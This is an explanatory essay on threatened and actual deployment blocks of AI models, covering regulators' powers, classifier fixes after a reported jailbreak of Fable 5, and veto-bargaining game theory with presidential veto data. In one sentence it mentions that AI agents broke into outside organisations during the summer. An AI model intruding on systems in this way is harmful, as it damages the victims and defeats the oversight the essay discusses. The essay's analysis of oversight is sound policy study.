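# Threatened deployment blocks and their effect on how AI models are designed and tested

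## What a threatened deployment block is and who can make one

A deployment block is an order or decision that stops an AI model's release or takes a model out of use after its release. In June 2026, for example, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and its developer, Anthropic, suspended the model for all users (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A threatened block is a stated or clearly implied intention to impose one unless something changes. A developer facing such a threat may build a safer model or test it more thoroughly. It may also make a narrow change that does little beyond satisfying the objector, wait, or dispute the objector's judgement and authority.

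A reviewer is anyone who judges a model before or after release, including government regulators, safety bodies inside the company and outside evaluators. Design choices are a developer's decisions about training, safeguards, features and access rules. Decisions about tests need a separate name because a developer can change either the model or its tests without changing the other.

### The stages of a release

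A developer begins by training the model. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model acquires general abilities from a very large body of data. Later training shapes its behaviour, including which requests it declines. Outside reviewers seldom have power over training, though the company itself can stop or slow it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Florida is using a child safety lawsuit to seek restrictions on OpenAI's future model development, according to the law firm TLT (2026).

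Some safeguards are part of the training, and others operate around the finished model. The second kind includes safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. The developer chooses how readily a classifier triggers. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and accepted that users would find this frustrating. A reviewer can press for a stricter setting, and the developer can make this change without altering the model itself.

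Pre-deployment testing then measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers look for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. This is the first stage at which outside reviewers regularly take part, and in the United States they do so by invitation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a framework that would let developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

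The company's leadership decides whether to release a model unless a law gives someone else a say. A regulator with blocking power can refuse the release, and so can an internal safety body if the company has given it that authority.

Access rules determine who gets the model and on what terms. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few approved users and adds more later. Access rules and safeguards can also turn one model into two products. For example, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The executive order also gives the government a role in access, since participating developers can choose the early partners together with officials.

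After release, the developer still updates classifiers, tightens or loosens access, and sometimes withdraws a model. A reviewer can ask for any of these changes, and a regulator may be able to require them.

The timing of an objection affects what the developer can readily offer in response. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks of the June order, but pretraining a new model is a far larger undertaking. Objections late in the process are therefore likely to lead to classifier changes and access limits much more often than to new models, whatever the reviewer would have preferred.

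### Orders, threats, advice and pressure

The June order was an actual block, legally binding and effective immediately. Its text covered only foreign nationals, but the suspension applied to everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A block can therefore reach further in practice than its text does.

A threatened block requires an intention and a condition, so a power to block is not in itself a threat, although a developer may well plan around it. EU law provides a way for such a power to become a threat. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before any such request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the model is a general-purpose one that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", and the developer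 offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer in that dialogue can infer that a request may follow if it offers nothing, even if no official mentions one.

How much pressure a threat exerts depends partly on the reversion point, meaning what happens if the two sides reach no agreement. For an AI model, that is usually no release or continued delay, but legislators can change it. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced on November 10, would generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's (NSA) recommendations before deploying. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A slow reviewer would therefore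 lose its leverage. California officials have proposed the reverse for emergencies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a halt order that would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. The threat must also be credible, meaning the other side believes the reviewer would carry it out.

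Advice carries no comparable consequence. In October 2026, for example, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the minister's announcement created no new regulatory powers and placed no obligations on AI developers.

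A request that a company can lawfully refuse, but would be unwise to, is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the testing framework that followed is voluntary. Yet ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a different legal power, export controls, against a model already on the market. Any developer now considering declining a government test knows this. Whether it feels threatened depends on its own beliefs, which outsiders rarely see. It is therefore safer to call such a request a threatened block only if somebody stated the consequence or the circumstances made it plain, and to call it pressure otherwise.

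### Three kinds of reviewer

Regulators are the reviewers that can hold a legal power to stop a model against the developer's will. As of late 2026 their powers vary widely:

- The European Commission has been able since August 2 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
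- The US federal government has no general licensing power over AI models, but it can restrict foreign access to them through export controls.
- The UK government tests models with the developers' cooperation, and Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October it tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products.
- California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam, in *United States*, summarises, but cannot order an emergency shutdown.

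In September, a bipartisan group of senators debated a power to block unsafe models, with a right to challenge a block in federal court, but they left for the election recess without acting, CNA reported. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to be slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

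A company safety body has whatever authority the company's rules give it, while the company itself can stop its model for any reason. TLT reports, for example, that OpenAI pulled its next-generation model in September over alignment failures. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell whether an internal reviewer forced such a decision or executives made it on their own.

Outside evaluators can test models and report what they find, but they cannot block a deployment, and they depend on others for access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with deep technical expertise, lost access to frontier models when the Trump administration barred testers outside the United States from using them, but by October it had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ten AI companies have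 since promised to permit some independent testing under a declaration called the Paris call, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this.

An evaluator with no formal power can therefore set off a block if its report reaches an office that can impose one. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, which also contains the export control bureau behind the June order. By October the department's standards institute had a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

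### How a developer can respond

Seven responses cover most of what a developer might do when a reviewer threatens or imposes a block.

| Response | What would count as evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Substantive redesign | The developer retrains the model or rebuilds its safeguards, and tests that go beyond the reviewer's original example show that dangerous uses have become harder |
| Narrow fix | The reported problem disappears, but close variants of it still work |
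| Changed tests | The developer adds tests, testers or testing time; the model itself may stay the same |
| Delay or staged release | A dated launch plan slips, or the developer limits the launch to approved users |
| Withdrawal from a market | The model is absent from one jurisdiction while the developer sells it in others |
| Legal or political contest | The developer files suit, lobbies, or backs legislation on the reviewer's powers |
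| Discrediting the reviewer | The developer attacks the reviewer's competence or motives, apart from any argument about the model |

The hardest distinction to make from outside is between a redesign and a narrow fix. If a reviewer repeats only the prompt that first caused alarm, the model will refuse in both cases, so someone also has to test variants of that prompt. Delay is ambiguous too, because a developer can spend the extra weeks on safety work or simply wait for the reviewer to relent.

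Companies can try to shape a blocking power politically without opposing the power itself. In an October 15 letter to California's governor, Anthropic argued that governments should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, which would leave the decision to a judge rather than the reviewer. It opposed any duty to build a "kill switch" for whole models and preferred narrower measures, such as disabling a single AI agent or cutting off one customer, CNA reported.

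A developer can respond to an order in several ways at once. Before the end of June, Anthropic had responded by adding a classifier, reopening Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations, promising the government wider access for tests, and arguing publicly that the problem had been minor.

### A concession and a lower risk

A concession is a change that a developer makes to meet a reviewer's objection, whether or not it lowers the risk. For example, Anthropic says that the new Fable 5 classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, which answers the objection. It also says that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the report. If so, an attacker who lost this route could have turned to another model, and the main practical effect fell on ordinary programmers, whose harmless requests the classifier now flags more often.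 Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, because it makes the suspension look unnecessary. But other concessions could also meet an objection without lowering the risk, and the success rate against the reported technique can't show whether that has happened. Finding out requires measuring, before and after the change, what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow.

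A developer can also reduce risk without making a concession. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, though no reviewer had yet objected to the released model.

### Why a change after a threat does not prove that the threat caused it

The effect of a threat is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the threat, but only the first can be observed. When a design change follows a threat, at least four other explanations for the change are possible.

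The developer may have already intended to make the change. Anthropic describes updating its classifiers as routine work, and it had cooperated with the US government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years before June 2026. Some of what it promised after the order would probably have happened anyway, and Anthropic says its commitments mix existing work with new proposals.

The same discovery, such as a jailbreak found by researchers, can also prompt both the regulator's threat to block deployment and the developer's repair. The repair then comes after the threat but would have happened without it, though the threat may have sped it up.

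Customers, investors, lawsuits and public alarm can push a developer in the same direction as a regulator, and at the same time. No block was in force when Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay. But Anthropic had been preparing that autumn to offer its shares to the public for the first time, Congress was considering bills to block or shut down models, and AI agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer, so the delay is not a clear case of voluntary restraint.

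Finally, a company that expects an objection may strengthen its safeguards before anybody raises one, which leaves the reviewer no reason to threaten a block. The prospect of a block has then changed the safeguards without any threat on record. Counting only the changes that follow threats would miss this effect, and the count would be incomplete anyway because some threats stay private. Even the June order was an unpublished letter to one company, according to Schneider.

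Some evidence can help show whether a threat caused a change. Dated internal plans show what the developer meant to do before it heard from the reviewer. The threat is a more likely cause if the change matches the objection in detail and the developer had previously rejected it, and a less likely one if rival companies made the same change at the same time without being threatened. It also helps to see whether the developer keeps the change after the threat has gone. Statements by the parties deserve less weight, since a company gains from presenting a forced change as its own idea and a regulator gains from claiming credit.

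## How a veto threat changes an offer

Political scientists have studied threatened refusals mostly in legislatures, where a president can veto a bill but cannot rewrite it. Most of their models build on one that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1978. In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and McCarty (2004) describe it as a game in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a receiver accepts or vetoes it. They note that many other pairs bargain this way, such as an agency that writes a regulation and a court that may strike it down. An AI release roughly fits this pattern. The developer is the proposer because it decides what to build and submit, and the reviewer is the receiver.

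### One offer that the reviewer can only accept or refuse

The possible releases of a model can be placed on a line from 0 to 1. At 0 the developer releases nothing, which is also the reversion point, the outcome if an offer is vetoed. At 1 it releases the model with light safeguards, which is its ideal. The points in between are releases with heavier safeguards or narrower access, and they get stricter towards 0. Each side has an ideal point, and its loss is the distance between that point and the outcome.

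Suppose the reviewer's ideal is 0.25 and the developer knows it. A block and a release at 0.5 are both 0.25 away from that ideal, on opposite sides, so the reviewer will accept anything up to 0.5 and refuse anything looser. By convention, an indifferent reviewer accepts. The developer therefore offers 0.5, and the reviewer allows the release.

The power to block has changed the release even though no block has occurred, because without that power the developer would have chosen 1. As long as the developer knows the reviewer's preferences, it never makes an offer that it expects the reviewer to refuse. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power cannot be inferred from the frequency of vetoes. A regulator that has never blocked a model may therefore have changed every release it reviewed, or none of them.

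The veto's effect depends on the reviewer's ideal point. In this set-up, a reviewer accepts any release up to twice its ideal point. A reviewer with an ideal of 0.6 would accept a release at 1, so the developer offers 1, as it would if the reviewer had no veto. A reviewer with an ideal of 0 would refuse every release, so the developer gains nothing by offering a safer one. The veto leads to a stricter release only if the reviewer's ideal lies between 0 and 0.5, meaning that the reviewer wants the model released but on much tighter terms than the developer does.

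Even then, the developer concedes no more than it must. The release at 0.5 leaves the strict reviewer no better off than a block would have, and the developer gets the whole gain from the agreement because it makes the offer. Real bargainers may not settle on these terms. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts, and receivers sometimes reject low offers that would have left them better off. Cameron and McCarty warn that the ultimatum game differs from a veto game in several ways, and in 2004 they knew of little or no experimental work on veto games.

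### What a threat adds

With full information there would be no blocks and no point in threatening one. Both make sense once the developer is unsure what the reviewer will accept. Suppose that it thinks it faces one of three kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewer | Probability | Ideal point | Loss if no release | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
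| Moderate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Accommodating | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The developer has two offers worth considering, 0.5 and 1. All three reviewers would accept 0.5, so the developer would lose 0.5 for certain. Only the strict reviewer would refuse 1. With that offer, the developer loses nothing if the reviewer is moderate or accommodating and the full distance of 1 if the reviewer is strict, so the expected loss is 0.4. An offer between 0.5 and 1 would be worse than 1, since the strict reviewer would still refuse it and the other two would accept 1 anyway. The developer therefore offers 1 and takes a 40% risk of a block.

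Cameron and McCarty give the general condition for such a gamble. If the other receivers would accept c, the proposer should gamble whenever the probability of a strict receiver is below (c + q − 2e)/(c − q), where c is the proposer's ideal point, q is the reversion point and e is the strict receiver's ideal point. In this example the threshold is (1 + 0 − 0.5)/1, or 0.5, so the developer gambles at a probability of 0.4 and would stop above 0.5.

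In the model in *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989), the receiver, who corresponds to the reviewer here, sends a message before the proposer makes its offer. Economists call this message cheap talk because sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and it binds nobody. It can affect the outcome only by changing what the proposer believes.

Suppose that strict and moderate reviewers threaten to block a release at 1, while accommodating reviewers signal that they would accept it. If the developer hears no threat, it knows the reviewer is accommodating and offers 1. A threat rules out the accommodating type, leaving strict with a prior probability of 0.4 and moderate with 0.2, so the chance that the reviewer is strict rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Offering 1 would now carry an expected loss of 2/3, so the developer offers 0.5, which carries a smaller, certain loss of 0.5.

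For this to last, each reviewer must be content with its part:

- The accommodating reviewer could threaten and get 0.5, but 0.5 is 0.4 away from its ideal and 1 is only 0.1 away. It prefers the looser release and has no reason to threaten.
- The moderate reviewer gets 0.5 by threatening, at a distance of 0.1. If it kept quiet it would get 1, at a distance of 0.4, so it threatens.
- The strict reviewer does equally well either way. It can threaten and accept 0.5, or keep quiet and block 1, and both leave it 0.25 from its ideal. It therefore has no reason to depart from the threat.

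The moderate reviewer is bluffing, since it would have accepted 1 if the developer had insisted. The bluff works because the strict reviewer makes the same threat and means it, and the developer cannot tell the two reviewers apart. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) gives a similar example with four types of president, one of whom bluffs. They add that the sincere type is indifferent because the example uses only a few types. With a continuous range of reviewers, some would both mean the threat and gain from making it.

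More precise messages would not help, because if strict reviewers had one that reliably brought an offer of 0.5, moderate reviewers would use it too. Matthews showed that talk in such a game can lead to at most two different offers, the proposer's favourite and a compromise. A developer can therefore learn from a regulator's warning alone that there is a problem, but it cannot reliably learn how large a concession the regulator needs.

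Threats can also convey no information. If all three reviewers made them, the developer could not tell the reviewers apart. It would still put the chance of a strict reviewer at 0.4 and offer 1, as before. Game theorists call this babbling. It is always a possible outcome, because reviewers have no reason to choose their words carefully if the developer ignores threats. If a regulator warns every developer about every model, developers may likewise learn nothing from its warnings.

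The threat is also informative only for some ideal points and probabilities. If the accommodating reviewer's ideal were 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would prefer 0.5 to 1 and would make the threat too, so the threat would convey no information. Bluffing moderate reviewers must also be less common than strict ones. If the probability of a strict reviewer were 0.2 and that of a moderate one 0.4, the chance of facing a strict one after a threat would be only 1/3, and the developer would offer 1 despite the threat.

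When threats work, the developer and the moderate reviewer both gain, and the other two reviewers end up as well off as before. The developer's expected loss falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because it no longer risks a block by a strict reviewer. Without threats, a strict reviewer blocks and the other two let the model out at 1. Counting a block as 0, threats raise the average outcome from 0.6 to 0.7. In this example, the threat makes the release stricter when the reviewer is moderate, but it turns a certain block into a release when the reviewer is strict, which affects the average more. Whether anybody is safer depends on how dangerous the release at 0.5 is, which the line does not measure.

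All three reviewers in this example accept the compromise of 0.5, but a fourth who opposed any release would threaten a veto and then refuse the compromise too. Matthews noted the irony that the compromise is the only offer the reviewer ever vetoes, because the developer makes its favourite offer only after hearing that the reviewer will accept it. A block after a concession therefore does not prove that the concession was a sham, since it may be that no concession would have satisfied the reviewer.

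### A public pledge that is costly to break

Cheap talk does not bind the reviewer to a later decision. *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* (Ingberman and Yao, 1991) models a president who commits himself by announcing which bills he will accept, and who is worse off if he then signs one he had promised to veto. When the model is applied to deployment, the developer knows the reviewer's preferences perfectly, so there is no bluffing. The threat works because it changes what the reviewer will want to do later.

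If the developer knows that the moderate reviewer's ideal is 0.6, then without a pledge it offers 1, and the reviewer accepts and loses 0.4. Suppose the reviewer instead publicly pledges to block anything looser than 0.9, and would lose the equivalent of 0.3 by breaking the pledge, perhaps in reputation or political support. Accepting an offer of 1 would then mean a loss of 0.7, made up of 0.4 for distance and 0.3 for the broken pledge. Blocking would mean a loss of only 0.6, so the reviewer would block. The developer can work this out too, so it offers 0.9.

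A stricter pledge needs a larger penalty for breaking it. If the same reviewer had pledged to accept nothing above 0.6, the developer could still have offered 0.9. The reviewer would have had no reason to keep its pledge, since it would lose 0.6 whether it gave in or blocked. The penalty for breaking the pledge must be at least 0.6 to hold the developer to an offer of 0.6.

Whether a pledge binds also depends on the penalty for breaking it. Cameron and colleagues explain that Ingberman and Yao distinguished a "clear-cut" penalty, which is the same for any breach, from a "diffuse" one, which grows with the size of the breach. Suppose the moderate reviewer pledges to refuse any offer above 0.6, and the penalty for accepting one equals its distance from 0.6. If the developer offers 0.9 and the reviewer accepts, the reviewer loses 0.3 in distance and 0.3 in penalty. It would have lost less by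 making no pledge. A regulator that wants its pledge to bind should therefore promise something outsiders can check, such as refusing any model whose safeguards a named test team can bypass within a week. If it promises only to insist on "strong" safeguards, it can retreat a little at a time, and the developer will expect it to.

The two models suggest different things to look for after a threat. If the threat worked as information, the developer should have been uncertain about the reviewer beforehand and then changed its view. If it worked as a commitment, the reviewer should have risked losing public standing by backing down. Cameron and colleagues found that Matthews's model fits the record of US legislation better. A private letter to one company, the form the June 2026 order took, puts little of a regulator's public standing at risk until somebody reveals it.

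### Refusing now to get a better offer later

If a reviewer blocks a release, the developer can usually submit another version. When both sides know each other's preferences, this doesn't change the offer. Cameron and McCarty report a 2002 proof by Primo that the proposer then makes the same offer in every round, almost regardless of how patient either side is. A reviewer that turned down an offer of 0.5 would just be offered 0.5 again.

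When the developer is unsure how strict the reviewer is, a refusal suggests that the reviewer is strict, and the developer may respond with a stricter release. A moderate reviewer can exploit this by refusing an offer it prefers to no release. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. The risk that talks will break down after the refusal, leaving both sides with no release, limits this tactic.

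Their numerical example uses the same strict and moderate ideal points, 0.25 and 0.6. Suppose the developer first offers 1, then offers 0.5 if the reviewer refuses and talks continue. A moderate reviewer loses 0.4 by accepting 1. If it refuses, it loses 0.1 when talks continue and 0.6 when they fail. If talks fail with probability ρ, its expected loss from refusing is 0.1 + 0.5ρ, which reaches 0.4 when ρ is 0.6. When ρ is above 0.6, a moderate reviewer accepts the first offer, so the developer can infer from a refusal that the reviewer is strict.

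When the chance of breakdown is below 0.6, the moderate reviewer has reason to hold out. At a 10% chance, its expected loss from refusing is only 0.15. The developer can foresee this refusal but, with the probabilities in the table, should still open with 1, because the accommodating reviewer will accept at once and the other two will probably accept 0.5 later. The developer's expected loss is then 0.33, compared with 0.37 if it opens with 0.75, the loosest release a moderate reviewer would accept immediately, and 0.5 if it opens with 0.5. If the reviewer is moderate, it blocks a release it did not much mind, and the developer then makes a real concession. An outsider who saw only the block and the concession would probably overestimate how dangerous the reviewer thought the first version was.

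The same reasoning can help predict which blocks are likely. Cameron argued in 2000 that a minor bill may never return to the agenda after a veto, while important bills have powerful backers who bring them back. He therefore expected presidents to veto important bills more often, and Congress to pass them again more often but concede less. A flagship AI model probably resembles an important bill. Its developer has spent too much to abandon it, so a reviewer can refuse it once with little risk of ending the talks. Deadlines discourage strategic vetoes, since a president has less to gain from one near the end of a legislative session, when no better offer can follow.

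Reputation also carries over from one case to the next. In McCarty's 1997 model, which he and Cameron summarise, a president and Congress bargain over a series of bills. A president who looks tough on the first bill gets better terms on the second, and Congress can anticipate this by accommodating him early. It concedes less towards the end of his term, when he has less use for a reputation. If regulators behave similarly, a developer may concede a lot to a new reviewer more because the reviewer is new than because the AI model is risky, and later developers may concede less to the same reviewer.

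It is unsettled how much repeated bargaining helps the reviewer. If the developer cannot promise to stop making concessions, a reviewer with private preferences may wait for better terms. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that this can largely wipe out the proposer's bargaining power when both sides are patient. They also found that, under some conditions, the proposer can do as well as if it could commit itself. It does this by "leapfrogging": first making an offer that only the hardest receivers will accept, then a more demanding one to those who remain. In the example, the developer would first offer a strict release. An accommodating reviewer would turn that down because it wants a more useful product on the market, and the developer could then safely offer 1. The same tactic does not work for a seller, because a buyer never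 objects that a price is too low.

### The cost of blocking, and smaller sanctions

So far the reviewer has lost only the release itself by blocking. In practice, a block may also anger users, provoke a lawsuit or embarrass the reviewer if the danger turns out to be small. Suppose these consequences add 0.2 to the strict reviewer's loss from blocking. That loss is now 0.45, so the reviewer will accept any release up to 0.7. If they added 0.5 instead, it would accept any release up to 1, and a developer that knew this could ignore its threats. The developer acts on its own estimate of the added loss, so a reviewer loses leverage if everyone expects it to suffer for a block, even if they are wrong.

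*Presidents’ Vetoes and Audience Costs* examines this problem with surveys taken after presidents threatened a veto but before they carried it out. On average, respondents opposed a veto, though their views varied greatly with the policy at stake. Similarly, a regulator would probably lose less public standing by blocking a model after a widely reported attack than by blocking a popular coding assistant over a flaw that few people understand.

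Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that very strict laws can lead to weak regulation. Some agencies have no effective power except to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so severe that an agency can hardly ever do it, and companies know this, so the implied threat has little credibility. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces, which has no believable response to a small incursion.

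Their remedy is an enforcement pyramid. At the base, where most enforcement happens, the agency tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty and then a criminal prosecution, then suspends the licence, and finally revokes it. The agency moves up a step when the company resists and back down when it cooperates. This gives the agency a proportionate response to each offence and means that a company that delays faces heavier sanctions. It also makes bluffing easier, since the company has to guess which sanction the agency would use.

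A milder sanction can have a stronger effect on the offer. In the worked example, suppose again that a full block would add 0.5 to the strict reviewer's loss, so that it would let even 1 through. Now give the reviewer a second power, to limit the release to approved users. Using this power sets the outcome at 0.3 and adds only 0.1 to the reviewer's loss, bringing the total to 0.15. The reviewer will now refuse any offer looser than 0.4, so the developer has to offer 0.4 instead of 1. Unlike a veto, the second power lets the reviewer replace the developer's outcome with one of its own.

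Among AI regulators, the European Commission comes closest to this arrangement because its options range from a structured dialogue to a recall. In June 2026, the US government's options ranged from voluntary testing to export controls, with little in between.

The evidence that the pyramid works is weaker than the argument for it. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a classification of 96 Australian agencies that found a group of "benign big guns", which had enormous powers but almost never used them. Drug and vehicle safety regulators, for example, could keep a costly new product off the market. One observer described the broadcasting regulator's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and their restraint is equally consistent with a threat so effective that nobody tests it and a threat that nobody believes. Braithwaite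 (1989), in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called his own proposals tentative and asked how far a regulator can bluff its way to an image of invincibility. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the "benign big gun" idea as a general theory of social action, citing evidence that non-violent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. That evidence concerns violence, so it is only loosely relevant to product licences.

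### How well the models fit AI releases

A reviewer cannot read an AI model the way a president can read a bill before deciding whether to veto it, and the developer usually knows much more about what the model can do. The bargaining models above fit this situation poorly, since they assume that the developer is unsure about the reviewer and that both understand the offer. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) fits better. In its model, neither side knows at first what the receiver ought to want, and the proposer designs the study that will inform the decision. The paper shows that the proposer often does best with no study or a simple pass-or-fail one, and that control over the evidence helps it most when the two sides start far apart. A developer that runs its own safety tests would then have more power over the reviewer than the Romer-Rosenthal model allows.

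Safety also has many dimensions. A release can be strict about cyberattacks and lax about biological weapons, or have strong classifiers and open access. If safety were a single scale, every concession would move the release towards what the reviewer wants. With several dimensions, the developer can choose the concession it minds least among those that would end the objection, and the result is a narrow fix. Cameron and McCarty say that most results of the simpler models would survive extra dimensions, except in models where one side signals its preferences, such as Matthews's. They call the multidimensional case an open question. Extra dimensions might make threats more informative, since a reviewer that objects to one feature has less to gain from exaggerating about the others.

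The take-it-or-leave-it offer is another simplification. A developer could instead present several versions and let the reviewer choose, as *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyses. In the worked example, offering a choice between 0.5 and 1 would produce the same releases as an informative threat, without the reviewer having to say anything beforehand. The strict and moderate reviewers would pick 0.5 and the accommodating one would pick 1. If the developer added a third version just below 0.7, the moderate reviewer would pick it over 0.5, which would improve the developer's result further. Developers can offer several versions fairly easily when these differ only in classifier settings or access rules, but much less easily when they require separately trained models.

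Neither side is a single actor. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* argues that past research made presidential threats look weak partly because it treated Congress as a unit with firm control over its agenda. Companies are divided too. Ayres and Braithwaite quote a nursing home administrator who said that without inspectors the staff would have no power over the owner, and Braithwaite watched mine safety directors take inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office would not pay to fix. A threat against an AI developer may likewise give its safety team an argument for a change the team already wanted. It is then hard to say what the company would have done without the threat, because its staff disagreed.

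A court or a politician may reverse a block. The basic model can include this, since Congress can override a veto. Suppose a minister whose ideal is 0.4 can overrule the strict reviewer, whose ideal is 0.25. The minister prefers any release up to 0.8 to none, so the developer can offer 0.8 and the reviewer cannot stop it. A minister stricter than the reviewer would make no difference in this model, though a real one might push the reviewer to block. Courts fit the model less well, because judges mostly consider whether the reviewer acted lawfully, and they take time. If the block stays in force until the court rules, as in California's emergency proposal, even an unlawful block could cost the developer weeks of sales.

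Those weeks matter most when rivals are about to release models, because a block then harms the developer more and achieves less for the reviewer. If a rival's launch raised the developer's loss from being blocked from 1 to 1.5, the expected loss from offering 1 in the worked example would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the developer would offer 0.5 before hearing any threat. A reviewer could easily take credit for that lower offer. But if a rival that the reviewer cannot stop has already released a similar model at 0.8, blocking this one no longer keeps the capability out of use, and a reviewer that cares about overall risk would let through anything up to 0.8. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rested partly on an argument of this kind.

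## What presidential veto threats have achieved

US presidents have threatened to veto hundreds of bills since 1945. Each version of a bill is on the public record, so researchers can check whether Congress removed the provisions the president objected to. When a threatened bill passed, Congress had usually removed some of those provisions, but much less often all of them. It is harder to establish how much of this the threat caused.

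### Threatened bills from 1945 to 1992

Cameron and colleagues tested the information and commitment models of threats on 443 bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. They searched presidential papers, congressional histories and two newspapers for threats against each bill. A statement counted as a threat if the president or certain officials said he would veto the bill, or if he expressed severe reservations and implied a veto. Speculation by members of Congress did not count.

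For each threatened bill, coders listed the president's objections and checked whether the final text had changed on those points after the threat. They recorded no concession, some concessions, or capitulation, meaning Congress had met every objection. At least two people coded each bill, with 96% agreement on threats and 91% on concessions.

Of the 106 threatened bills in the sample, Congress made no concessions on 33, made some on 63, and capitulated on 10. The study deliberately over-sampled vetoed bills, which are rare, so these counts can't be read as rates. It included all 162 vetoed bills of more than minor importance, but only a random sample of 281 signed ones. Among "ordinary" legislation, the lowest of its three classes of importance, it covered 96 of the 1,663 signed bills, so each one represents about 17. Since the president vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing,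 the raw counts make threats look less effective than they were.

| What followed the threat | Bills in the sample | Estimated share of threatened bills |
|---|---|---|
| No concession, then a veto | 33 | 10% |
| Some concessions, then a veto | 36 | 11% |
| Some concessions, then a signature | 27 | 53% |
| Capitulation, then a signature | 10 | 26% |

Cameron and colleagues report the 53% figure, and the other shares come from applying their weights to the same counts. The 53% is uncertain because seven ordinary bills account for about 70% of the weight behind it. If the random sample had included four such bills instead of seven, the estimate would have been about 44%.

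Even so, in about half of the cases, presidents signed bills that met only some of their objections. This conflicts with the commitment model, in which a president who pledges to veto a bill unless Congress meets his terms always keeps the pledge. Coding errors are unlikely to explain the conflict, since the error rate would have to approach 58.5% before the pattern became statistically compatible with the model. The finding is evidence against the idea that presidents bind themselves to their full list of demands, but it doesn't show that half of their threats were empty. A president who lists ten objections and says he will veto a bill "in its present form" breaks no promise by signing it once Congress has fixed six of them.

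The information model did better, partly because it is harder to refute. It predicts that a president who makes no threat will sign the bill, yet 93 of the 162 vetoed bills had drawn no recorded threat. These vetoes don't refute the model, because it also allows for situations in which nobody pays attention to messages. To make it testable, Cameron and colleagues had to assume that presidents don't issue threats in those situations. Under that assumption, the 33 threats that brought no concession count against the model. In 18 of these cases Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of doing so, and it may have made concessions too small for the legislative histories to mention. Five others looked like attempts to provoke a politically damaging veto, which left ten unexplained.

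The study's larger gap is that it did not measure how often Congress dropped similar provisions when the president had made no threat. Bills change a great deal on their way through Congress, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how much effect the threats had.

### Threatened provisions and similar unthreatened ones

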